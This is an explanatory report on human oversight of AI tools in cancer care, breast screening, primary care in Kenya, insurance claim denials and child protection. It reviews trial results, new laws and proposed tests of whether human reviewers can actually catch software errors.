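| | Before the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, high-risk appointments | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversations, other appointments | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Conversations, patients who died | 19.5% | 31.4% |
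| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Among the outcomes near the end of life, only the change in cancer drug use was statistically significant. Use fell by about three percentage points before adjustment. After adjustment for clinic and time period, the odds of receiving the drugs were 75% lower, a much bigger effect than in the raw figures. The size of the effect is very uncertain because only 24 patients in the comparison group had received the drugs so late. Among patients the model had flagged, the drop was smaller (from 8.3% to 7.2%) and could have been due to chance.

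The model was far from a complete guide to which patients needed a conversation. About 35% of high-risk patients died by the end of the study, compared with 3% of the others, but there were so many others that they accounted for 622 of the 1,417 deaths. In an earlier study, *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019), clinicians thought 59% of 171 patients on a high-risk list were suitable for a conversation in the coming week. The average predicted risk was almost the same for suitable patients (67%) as for the rest (64%), so the clinicians must have based their judgments on something other than predicted risk.

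The trial doesn't show whether patients' lives improved, because nobody measured their quality of life. The drop in cancer drugs given in the last two weeks of life is encouraging, because guidelines class such treatment as poor care. But it is another proxy for quality of life, and a patient not getting the drugs would count as a success even if they had wanted them.

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) describes a short questionnaire sent to 2,267 high-risk patients after the reminders had become routine at Penn. About half answered, and 62% of those said they were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. This is a reason not to treat a high predicted risk as a sign that the patient wants less treatment. Patients might have answered differently about a particular drug with a small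 chance of helping, which is a good reason to have the conversation.

Takvorian and colleagues mainly tested whether further prompts would help. Over six months, 11.2% of patients had a documented conversation with the routine reminders alone. The rate was 11.5% when either clinicians also saw how they compared with colleagues or patients received the questionnaire. With both, it was 14.1%, a gain that only just reached statistical significance. More than 80% of these high-risk patients still had no conversation on record. Some clinicians may have talked to their patients without filling in the form, but prompts alone evidently don't give clinicians time for these conversations or make them easier.

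### Palliative care unless someone objects

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a replication outside Penn, a trial of 562 people with advanced lung cancer or certain cancers of the digestive system at 15 community clinics in Tennessee. A scoring rule based on national guidelines identified patients who might benefit from palliative care, in which specialists treat symptoms and discuss what patients want while cancer treatment continues.

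In about half of the clinics, the oncologist received a message saying that a referral would go ahead. She had 48 hours to opt out and was asked to give a reason. If she did nothing, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment. In these clinics, 44% of patients saw a palliative specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8% in the others.

By Baum and Laux's test, the oncologist was on the loop, because the referral went ahead if she did nothing, and the patient was in the loop, because nothing happened unless the patient agreed. Oncologists opted out for about 10% of patients, while 37% of the patients the nurses could then approach didn't accept. If the oncologists' silence had also counted as the patient's consent, about a hundred people would have had an appointment they didn't want.

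Among patients who died during the trial, 6 of 92 in the default-referral clinics received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 in the other clinics. The difference is in the same direction as the result at Penn, but the numbers are small. Parikh and colleagues also measured quality of life, which didn't improve, and patients didn't feel more "heard and understood". Only 78 of the 269 patients in the survey part of the trial completed a follow-up at 24 weeks, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Most patients who saw a specialist had only about three visits, fewer than in some earlier trials that found a benefit.

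*Serious illness conversations and quality of end-of-life care* (2025) found that patients with blood cancers who had a serious illness conversation were less likely to receive cancer drugs near death. But the study was not randomised, and people who are willing to talk about dying may already want less treatment, so the conversation may not have caused the difference.

### Tumour boards and geriatric assessment

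Other specialists can also raise what a model left out. Surgeons and oncologists at a tumour board see the scans and the pathology report, but the patient usually isn't there. Someone who has spoken to her must tell the board what she wants from treatment, preferably before it sees a model's ranking of treatments. Otherwise, the specialists can discuss her case thoroughly and still overlook her aims.

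A geriatric assessment is more systematic. It checks how well an older patient walks, eats, remembers things and manages at home. Mohile and colleagues (2021) tested it in a US trial of 718 people aged 70 or over with advanced cancer. When oncologists received the results with recommendations, 51% of patients had serious side effects, compared with 71% under usual care, and survival was similar. An assessment like this could show the oncologist that the woman will probably lose her independence if she has chemotherapy, but it doesn't establish how many months of life she would give up to keep it.

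Specialists can also check a model's list before anyone contacts the patients. In the trial plan *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, palliative specialists do a weekly review of the 40 primary care patients with the highest scores. They can look through a patient's records before recommending a referral, or set the patient aside for 90 days. This protects patients from unsuitable referrals, but it can't help anyone who ranks below the top 40.

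### Recording why someone said no

Knowing why someone declined a recommendation can improve the next one. In the Tennessee trial, for example, the oncologists' most common reasons for opting out were that the patient's symptoms weren't severe enough (12 cases), that something particular to the patient stood in the way (7) and that it was too early (7). Only four patients gave reasons. Two said their symptoms were under control, and two said they already had too many appointments.

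Someone needs to interpret reasons like these before anyone changes the software. If oncologists often write "too early", the scoring rule may be flagging people too soon, or the oncologists may believe, as many do, that palliative care is only for the last stage of an illness. In that case, raising the threshold would build into the rule a mistaken belief that the trial's designers wanted to overcome. For the two patients with too many appointments, a more practical change could be to offer the visit by video or on a day when they are coming in anyway.

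It also matters whose reason led to an override. Suppose oncologists decline a chemotherapy recommendation for 50 patients over the age of 80, and in 30 cases they record that the patient wanted to stay at home. A developer could eliminate the overrides by retraining the model to recommend chemotherapy less often to people over 80, but that would also steer the next patient over 80 away from a treatment she might want. It would be better to add a question about living at home, so that each patient's answer can change her own ranking. If the oncologists recorded only "clinician disagreed", the developer wouldn't know which change to make.

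### Do clinicians know what their patients want?

So far, a human in front of the loop has meant a clinician who sets the aims with the patient. If she guesses what the patient wants, she may do no better than the software. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites research on women with breast cancer who were considering chemotherapy. Doctors believed that 96% of them would call living as long as possible a top priority, but only 59% of the patients did. A doctor who acted on that belief would put survival first for almost every patient, as a survival ranking does.

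Clinicians also misjudge prognosis, which determines how urgent it is to discuss quality of life with a patient. Manz and colleagues cite studies in which oncologists correctly identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within 6 to 12 months. Before the prompts began at Penn, even trained oncologists rarely documented a conversation about a patient's aims. A clinician who hasn't asked what the patient values will base her first judgement on her own assumptions, even if she records it before the ranking appears.

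The person in front of the loop may therefore need to be the patient. She would state her aims before or at the start of the appointment, and the clinician would put them into medical terms, correct any misunderstandings and then consult the software. A patient who would rather have the doctor decide can still say what she hopes for. A few questions can't prepare anyone for an illness she has never had, but she can change her mind once she knows what the treatments involve.

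### Patients who can't answer

A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't state her aims, so doctors normally ask a relative what she would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients made hypothetical treatment choices and their relatives or other representatives predicted those choices. The predictions were correct 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

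Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested in 2014 that software might do better. Their "patient preference predictor" would use surveys to estimate what people of the same age, sex and background would choose in the same situation. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. A language model trained on the patient's own words and past choices, such as emails, posts and medical decisions, would predict which treatment she would want. Earp and colleagues argue that this is feasible and desirable, but don't test it.

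Supporters point out that relatives are wrong in about a third of cases and often find the decision agonising. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) objects to the survey-based version with a comparison from law. Many people think a court shouldn't convict someone merely because most people in his position were guilty, and if they are right, it may also be wrong to withdraw a patient's treatment merely because most people like her would refuse it. The personal version partly avoids this objection because it uses evidence about her. But someone who wrote at 50 that she could never live in a wheelchair might feel differently at 80, after getting used to one.

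The accuracy of the predictions is also hard to establish. Researchers could ask healthy people about imaginary illnesses and compare their answers with the predictions, as they did with relatives, but nobody can check the prediction for a patient who is already unconscious. Her family might also defer to it for the same reasons that doctors defer to a software diagnosis, so it would be sensible to ask for their own view before showing them the prediction.

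People who can still speak could settle some of this in advance. The woman with cancer could record which treatments she would refuse, whether she would want anyone to consult a predictor, which of her writings it could use, and whether the doctors should follow its prediction or her family's account if the two differed.

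## What happens in hospitals, insurers and other services that use these systems?

Services that use AI every day differ greatly in how much their staff can check. In Swedish breast screening, at least one radiologist reads every scan, while doctors at one American insurer reportedly spent about a second on each refusal. People corrected the software best when they had time and their own information. However, none of these services set out to compare a human in the loop with a human in front of it.

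### Breast screening in Sweden

In ordinary screening, as Lund University explains, two breast radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and such radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make some of the double reading unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a version with AI, which works like this:

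1. The software gives each examination a risk score.
2. A low score sends the examination to one radiologist, and a high score sends it to two.
3. The software marks suspicious areas on the images.
4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The radiologists are in the loop because they read every examination. But the software determines how many radiologists read each one, so if it scores a cancer too low, only one radiologist reads that examination.

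The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The other figures are the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
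| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The trial's main outcome was the rate of these cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance that the rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole range is below the 20% limit, so screening with AI passed, though narrowly. Because the range includes an increase, the trial doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

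Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose by more than chance would explain. Most of that rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (calculated from the rates). That leaves about 65 extra cancers. Some would probably have turned up at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those doesn't benefit her. The rise held for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless, so overdiagnosis probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

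MASAI can't show how much the radiologists added, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. It also changed both the number of readers and the markings on the images, so their effects can't be separated. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell whether fewer women die of breast cancer. AJMC quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, but not to replace radiologists.

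### A background check at Penda Health

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what they enter in the patient's record. In an early version, the clinician had to request feedback, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it in January 2025:

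1. The clinician talks to the patient and types her notes as usual.
2. Whenever she leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reviews what she has written so far.
3. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which she can open or ignore. A serious one produces a red pop-up, which she must acknowledge.
4. She changes her entry or leaves it as it is. Her decision stands either way.

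Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. So a check that follows the clinician's judgement still has to come before she commits to it.

AI Consult comes fairly close to putting the clinician in front of the loop, because she writes her own diagnosis and plan before the model comments on them. However, a comment on her notes may influence the diagnosis she writes next. The tool also has no step for setting aims with the patient.

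For the 2025 study, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. A calculation from the published figures puts the share of visits with a treatment error at about 49% with the tool and 57% without it.

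These figures are less reliable than the number of visits suggests. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. After eight days, patients whose clinicians had the tool were about as likely to feel better as those whose clinicians did not, but only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

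The study also shows how easily clinicians can disregard a tool. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The figure was about the same among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software logged alerts but didn't display them. Penda then made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and told each how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group without the tool.

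That campaign made good advice more effective, but it also made it riskier for clinicians to disagree with the advice. The measure Penda used to rank clinicians doesn't distinguish alerts they ignored from alerts they rightly rejected. A clinician who knows her manager is counting red alerts may change a good plan to clear one.

### The randomized trial that followed

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool improved patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. Three of the trial's authors work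 for Penda, and two of them hold stock options in it, but an outside panel of Kenyan family physicians judged treatment failure without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The plausible range for this estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

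The panel did rate the records more highly when clinicians had the tool. It also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Doctors accepted too much of the deliberately wrong advice in the experiments, but at Penda the more common problem seems to have been that clinicians didn't fully use sound advice. One reason may be that this trial had no rewards or coaching to encourage them, though neither study tested coaching by itself.

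Rare but important catches are hard to see in such averages. Njeri, a clinician quoted by Michigan Public (2026), credits the tool with a child's diagnosis that she "would have missed on any other day". She sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. A few cases like that could matter a great deal to the families but barely change a failure rate of 2%. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths.

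### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

People who rely on a machine can lose the skills they need to correct it. The best-known evidence for this loss, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live video as the doctor watches. The doctor decides what to remove, so she is in the loop, but she may see the software's marks before she has searched that part of the picture herself.

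*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

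The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the software may not have caused it. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI, so there was no comparison group that carried on without it. The patients may have been different after the software arrived, or the season may have affected the results. The drop remained after adjusting for known differences, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Even if the software caused the drop, three months is too short to tell whether doctors had lost skill or had a lapse of attention that would pass once they got used to working without prompts again.

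By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors who had learned without it. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

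Penda's 2025 study also found signs of learning. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. Clinicians with the tool were apparently making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. They may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag. Penda didn't switch the tool off afterwards to test what they had retained.

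Whether clinicians answer before or after the AI gives its input might explain why skills seemed to fall in Poland and rise in Nairobi. AI Consult comments on an answer the clinician has already given, as a teacher marks an exercise, whereas the colonoscopy software points to the answer while the clinician is still searching. This is a guess, because the two services also differ in nearly every other way.

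### Insurers that deny claims in batches

Health insurers save money when they deny claims, and they employ the doctors who review proposed denials. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system checked each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the claim didn't match, the system passed it to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

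Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that no one loses care because the review happens after treatment. The patient can still be left with the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the doctor's role. A doctor had to approve the denials the system proposed, which made her a human in the loop, but at that speed she couldn't have judged the individual cases.

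UnitedHealth's subsidiary NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If so, an employee who thought a patient needed two more weeks had the authority to say so but could miss her target by doing it. UnitedHealth said the tool only helps staff plan care and isn't used to make coverage decisions.

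Patients sued both companies in 2023. In 2025 federal judges dismissed some of the claims and let others continue. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients were left mainly with the argument that the company had broken its contract, because its policies promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The judges ruled on whether the patients could bring their claims, not on whether either tool worked as alleged.

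### What California and Arizona now require

California's SB 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", took effect in January 2025. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), insurers had denied about a quarter of claims in the state the year before. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

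That list gives the reviewer something to look at besides the software's output. The law also requires a denial sent to the treating doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible, who might then have to defend it to a colleague. Regulators can inspect the software and fine insurers. The law sets maximum times for a decision, generally five business days before or during treatment and 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for a review. The deadlines help patients waiting for an answer but don't slow down a hurried reviewer.

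The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after June 30, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

The Arizona law doesn't mention AI. An earlier version would have prohibited insurers from using AI to deny a claim, but the final text omits that ban. Software may still recommend a denial as long as the director doesn't rely on it alone, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* presents the law as a step towards halting the use of AI in medical decisions. An advantage of the broader wording is that an insurer can't escape the law by arguing, as Cigna did, that its software isn't AI.

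Neither law requires a human in front of the loop. In Arizona, the director reviews "the denial", so she starts with a proposed decision. A regulator could interpret "independent medical judgment" to mean that she must read the file and record her own view before seeing the proposal, but the text doesn't say so. Both laws should rule out signing denials in batches. An outsider would need to know when reviewers opened each file to tell whether they had started reviewing cases or were just signing the same denials one at a time.

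Both laws restrict denials but let insurers use software alone to approve claims. That is sensible if the aim is to protect patients, who may go without treatment if a claim is wrongly denied. When software approves a claim by mistake, the insurer loses money.

### Child protection workers who caught errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has helped them by turning hundreds of items in public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the program labels the case a mandatory investigation. A worker who wants to close the case anyway needs a supervisor's approval.

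For a time, a software fault put wrong information into the calculation, often by recording zeros in place of a family's history. Many scores were only slightly off, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and examined how workers had responded to the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, including some from before the tool was introduced.

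Call workers noticed a lot of risk that the program had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the rest, which suggests that the call workers had chosen well.

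Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were somewhat more likely to reject a wrong label than a right one, but most wrong labels still led to an investigation. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to what workers did. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides, and workers might have thought it safer to investigate a family unnecessarily than to leave a child in danger.

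De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the caller and look at the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. People hired later might be less able to decide without it, a form of deskilling the study couldn't examine.

The results don't prove that workers recognised the errors, because someone who paid little attention to the score and relied on the call would produce much the same pattern. After the program arrived, workers investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones, so they didn't ignore it altogether. A "wrong" score here means one the program miscalculated, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. Nobody visited most of the families whose cases the workers closed, so wrongly closed cases mostly go undetected.

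### Staff to check, and staff to follow up

Software can find more problems than a service has staff to address. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the score, probably because its staff were already investigating as many as they could. The score changed which families they visited. When a worker overrides a low score to investigate a family, another family may have to wait.

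In the randomized trial at Penda, clinicians judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes. Only about 5% or 6% of those patients were tested, whether or not their clinician had AI Consult. The trial didn't establish why, but an alert has little value if the test is unavailable or nobody orders it. Penda learned to remove alerts for tests its clinics couldn't do.

The time a tool adds to a visit also depends on how a service uses it. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13 minutes without, and the extra time was mostly in visits where the model ran many checks. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Penda's leaders had pushed clinicians to act on alerts during most of the earlier study, which may explain the longer visits. The software costs only about four US cents per patient, but longer visits also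 make patients wait longer.

In Sweden, AI saved radiologists about 48,000 readings. If a radiologist could read 50 examinations an hour, that would free nearly 1,000 hours. The hospitals would also have 76 more women with cancer to treat, which would offset some of the saving by adding work in surgery and pathology that the count of readings doesn't include.

Insurers face the largest gap between the number of decisions to review and the staff to review them. Reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials at five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 70 doctors working full time for two months. A company could close that gap by hiring those doctors or proposing fewer denials.

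### Why review worked better in some places

These services differ in the amount of work, the time available, what the reviewer knows and what it costs her to disagree.

| | Volume | Time per decision | Information besides the output | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | 61,248 readings with AI | One or two readings | The same images | Possible blame if a marked area proves to be cancer |
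| Primary care | About 400 visits per clinician in 11 weeks | 11 to 16 minutes | The patient in the room | A click, plus a worse ranking in the 2025 study |
| Colonoscopy | 1,443 procedures without AI | The length of the examination | The same live video | Little, since the doctor can ignore a mark |
| Cigna's claims | 300,000 denials in two months | 1.2 seconds | A file that the doctor need not open | The time to open the file |
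| Child protection | 11,802 calls in three years | A phone call and a search of records | The caller and the original records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |

Cigna's doctors had so little time that nothing else about their position could have made much difference. Above some minimum, though, more time alone isn't enough. Clinical officers had 11 minutes and the patient in front of them, yet the panel judged their response to most red alerts inadequate.

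Independent information seems to matter more. The call workers in Pennsylvania could learn about a danger from the caller even if the software had recorded a zero. A radiologist sees the same image as the software, so both may miss a faint tumour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fault in the county's system was unusually easy to detect. The correct facts were in another window, whereas no file contains the correct reading of an ambiguous scan.

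The effort needed to reject a system's recommendation has to be judged together with the effort needed to accept it. Allegheny's workers rejected about a third of mandatory labels, even with the moderate obstacle of needing a supervisor's approval each time. At Cigna, reviewers could accept a proposed denial with a click but had to do actual work to reject it. If the denial was wrong, the patient bore the cost and had to appeal to correct it.

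These differences also affect whether a service could put its staff in front of the loop. A call worker could record her view in less than a minute at the end of the call, before the score appears. A radiologist could read the images before seeing the software's marks, though this would take up some of the time that AI saves. An insurance doctor would have to read the file first, which is impossible at 1.2 seconds per claim.

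## What makes oversight effective, and when is less of it better?

Review protects patients only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong output, has time to look for one, feels free to reject it and can stop it from taking effect. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, lacked the time. A service that doesn't provide these conditions can either change the reviewer's job so that she can do it or control the software without relying on her.

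### A signature instead of a safeguard

Two articles in leading medical journals argued in 2026 that the human in the loop is often a formality. The first is a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues. According to the summary reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, it gives three reasons why review fails:

- AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that no single doctor could.
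- A lone reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, can't detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.
- Clinicians work under too much pressure to question the output properly.

More time would help with the third problem but not the second. Suppose software misses a disease in 10% of all patients who have it, but in 20% of older women who have it and don't speak the local language. A doctor who sees ten such women in a year should expect two misses instead of one, and she couldn't tell the extra miss from bad luck. A hospital group with 1,000 such patients should expect 200 misses instead of 100, a difference that would be obvious if it counted them.

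Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three replacements. One is "co-reasoning", in which clinicians discuss a case and treat the AI's output as one opinion among several. Another is governance by the affected communities, with the power to suspend a harmful system. The third is to move legal responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The second and third would give power or responsibility to people who can look across more than one doctor's patients. Co-reasoning needs a rule about when the AI's answer is introduced, because an answer that comes first could anchor the whole discussion.

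The second article, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), in *The BMJ*, begins with a thyroid scan. An endocrinologist judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have treatment he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she could face a legal claim if the tool turns out to be right.

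This endocrinologist has already formed her own view, so judging first doesn't solve her problem. Suppose there are 100 such disagreements and the AI is right in three of them. If she orders a biopsy every time, 97 people have an unnecessary biopsy, and probably few of them complain. If she overrides the AI every time, three cancers are diagnosed later, and each could lead to a lawsuit. Ordering all the biopsies may be the right policy, but the reason should be the risk to patients rather than her risk of being sued.

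Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They also point out that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but emergency departments often use locally built risk scores that no regulator has examined, and the chatbots in primary care are often general-purpose products. So the clinician may be the only safeguard for the tools with the least outside testing.

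Oversight that is only a formality can do harm if people trust it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether such oversight adds protection or mainly persuades people to trust the AI. If it mainly persuades, a patient who would have asked for a second opinion may not do so because she thinks the endoscopist has already given one.

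Neither critique shows that review must fail. Allegheny's call workers noticed much of the risk that the county's faulty scores missed. But a hospital that relies on review should find out whether its own reviewers can do the same.

### Four conditions and their tests

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for all four from a system's purchase to its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

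A weakness in one condition limits the value of the others. Suppose a reviewer has time to look properly at 80% of the AI's wrong outputs, recognises 80% of those as wrong, is willing to overrule 80% of the ones she recognises, and stops 80% of the ones she overrules. She prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the errors. That is about the same share as the reviewer in the earlier arithmetic, who caught 40% and made a fairly good AI slightly worse. Training that raised her recognition to 100% would increase the total only to 51%.

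Knowledge is the hardest of the four to judge from daily experience. Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar quoted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), asks whether it is fair to sue a doctor who trusted an AI that had been right the last 20 times. A system that is wrong one time in ten would still be right 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so clinicians need figures from many more cases than they see themselves, and the background to use those figures. In discussions with 121 clinicians, van Voorst found that oversight suffered where they lacked digital literacy (*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*).

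A hospital can test reviewers' knowledge with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage. In a hospital, the software would have to reveal the error as soon as the reviewer signed and block any order that followed from it. Using old cases in a training session is safer, but people may concentrate harder there than at work.

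Seeding more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 8 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, while 40 out of 100 narrows the range to about 30% to 50%. The hospital should spread these errors among many correct outputs, so that it can also count how many right answers the reviewers reject, and because frequent errors would make them more suspicious than usual. The errors should also resemble the system's real mistakes, since a reviewer who catches an obvious error, such as a man recorded as pregnant, may still miss a wrong but plausible dose.

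Time is easier to measure, because the software can log when a reviewer opens a case and when she signs it. Suppose she has two hours to review 120 outputs, and a proper look at the record takes three minutes. She can check only 40 of them properly, so her signature on the other 80 is little assurance that they are correct. But a long time on the log doesn't prove that she was reading, and staff who know that managers watch the clock can leave a case open while they do something else. A better test combines review time with the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If they catch half in the morning and a fifth at the end of a busy shift, the hospital can estimate how many cases a reviewer can handle before her checking gets worse.

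Reviewers need more than an override button to have real authority, because they may recognise an error and approve it anyway, like a doctor who fears a legal claim or a clinician whose manager counts her red alerts. If reviewers record a first judgement before they see the AI's output, the hospital can find the cases where they disagreed with it and then gave in, and ask them privately why. A reviewer who gave in to avoid paperwork, rather than because the AI's reasons were convincing, lacks real authority.

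In November 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, voted to campaign for legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law is meant to remove one source of pressure on doctors, and it would help the endocrinologist with her thyroid scan. It could also protect a doctor who carelessly rejects good advice, so courts would still need to ask whether the doctor's own judgement met the ordinary standard of care.

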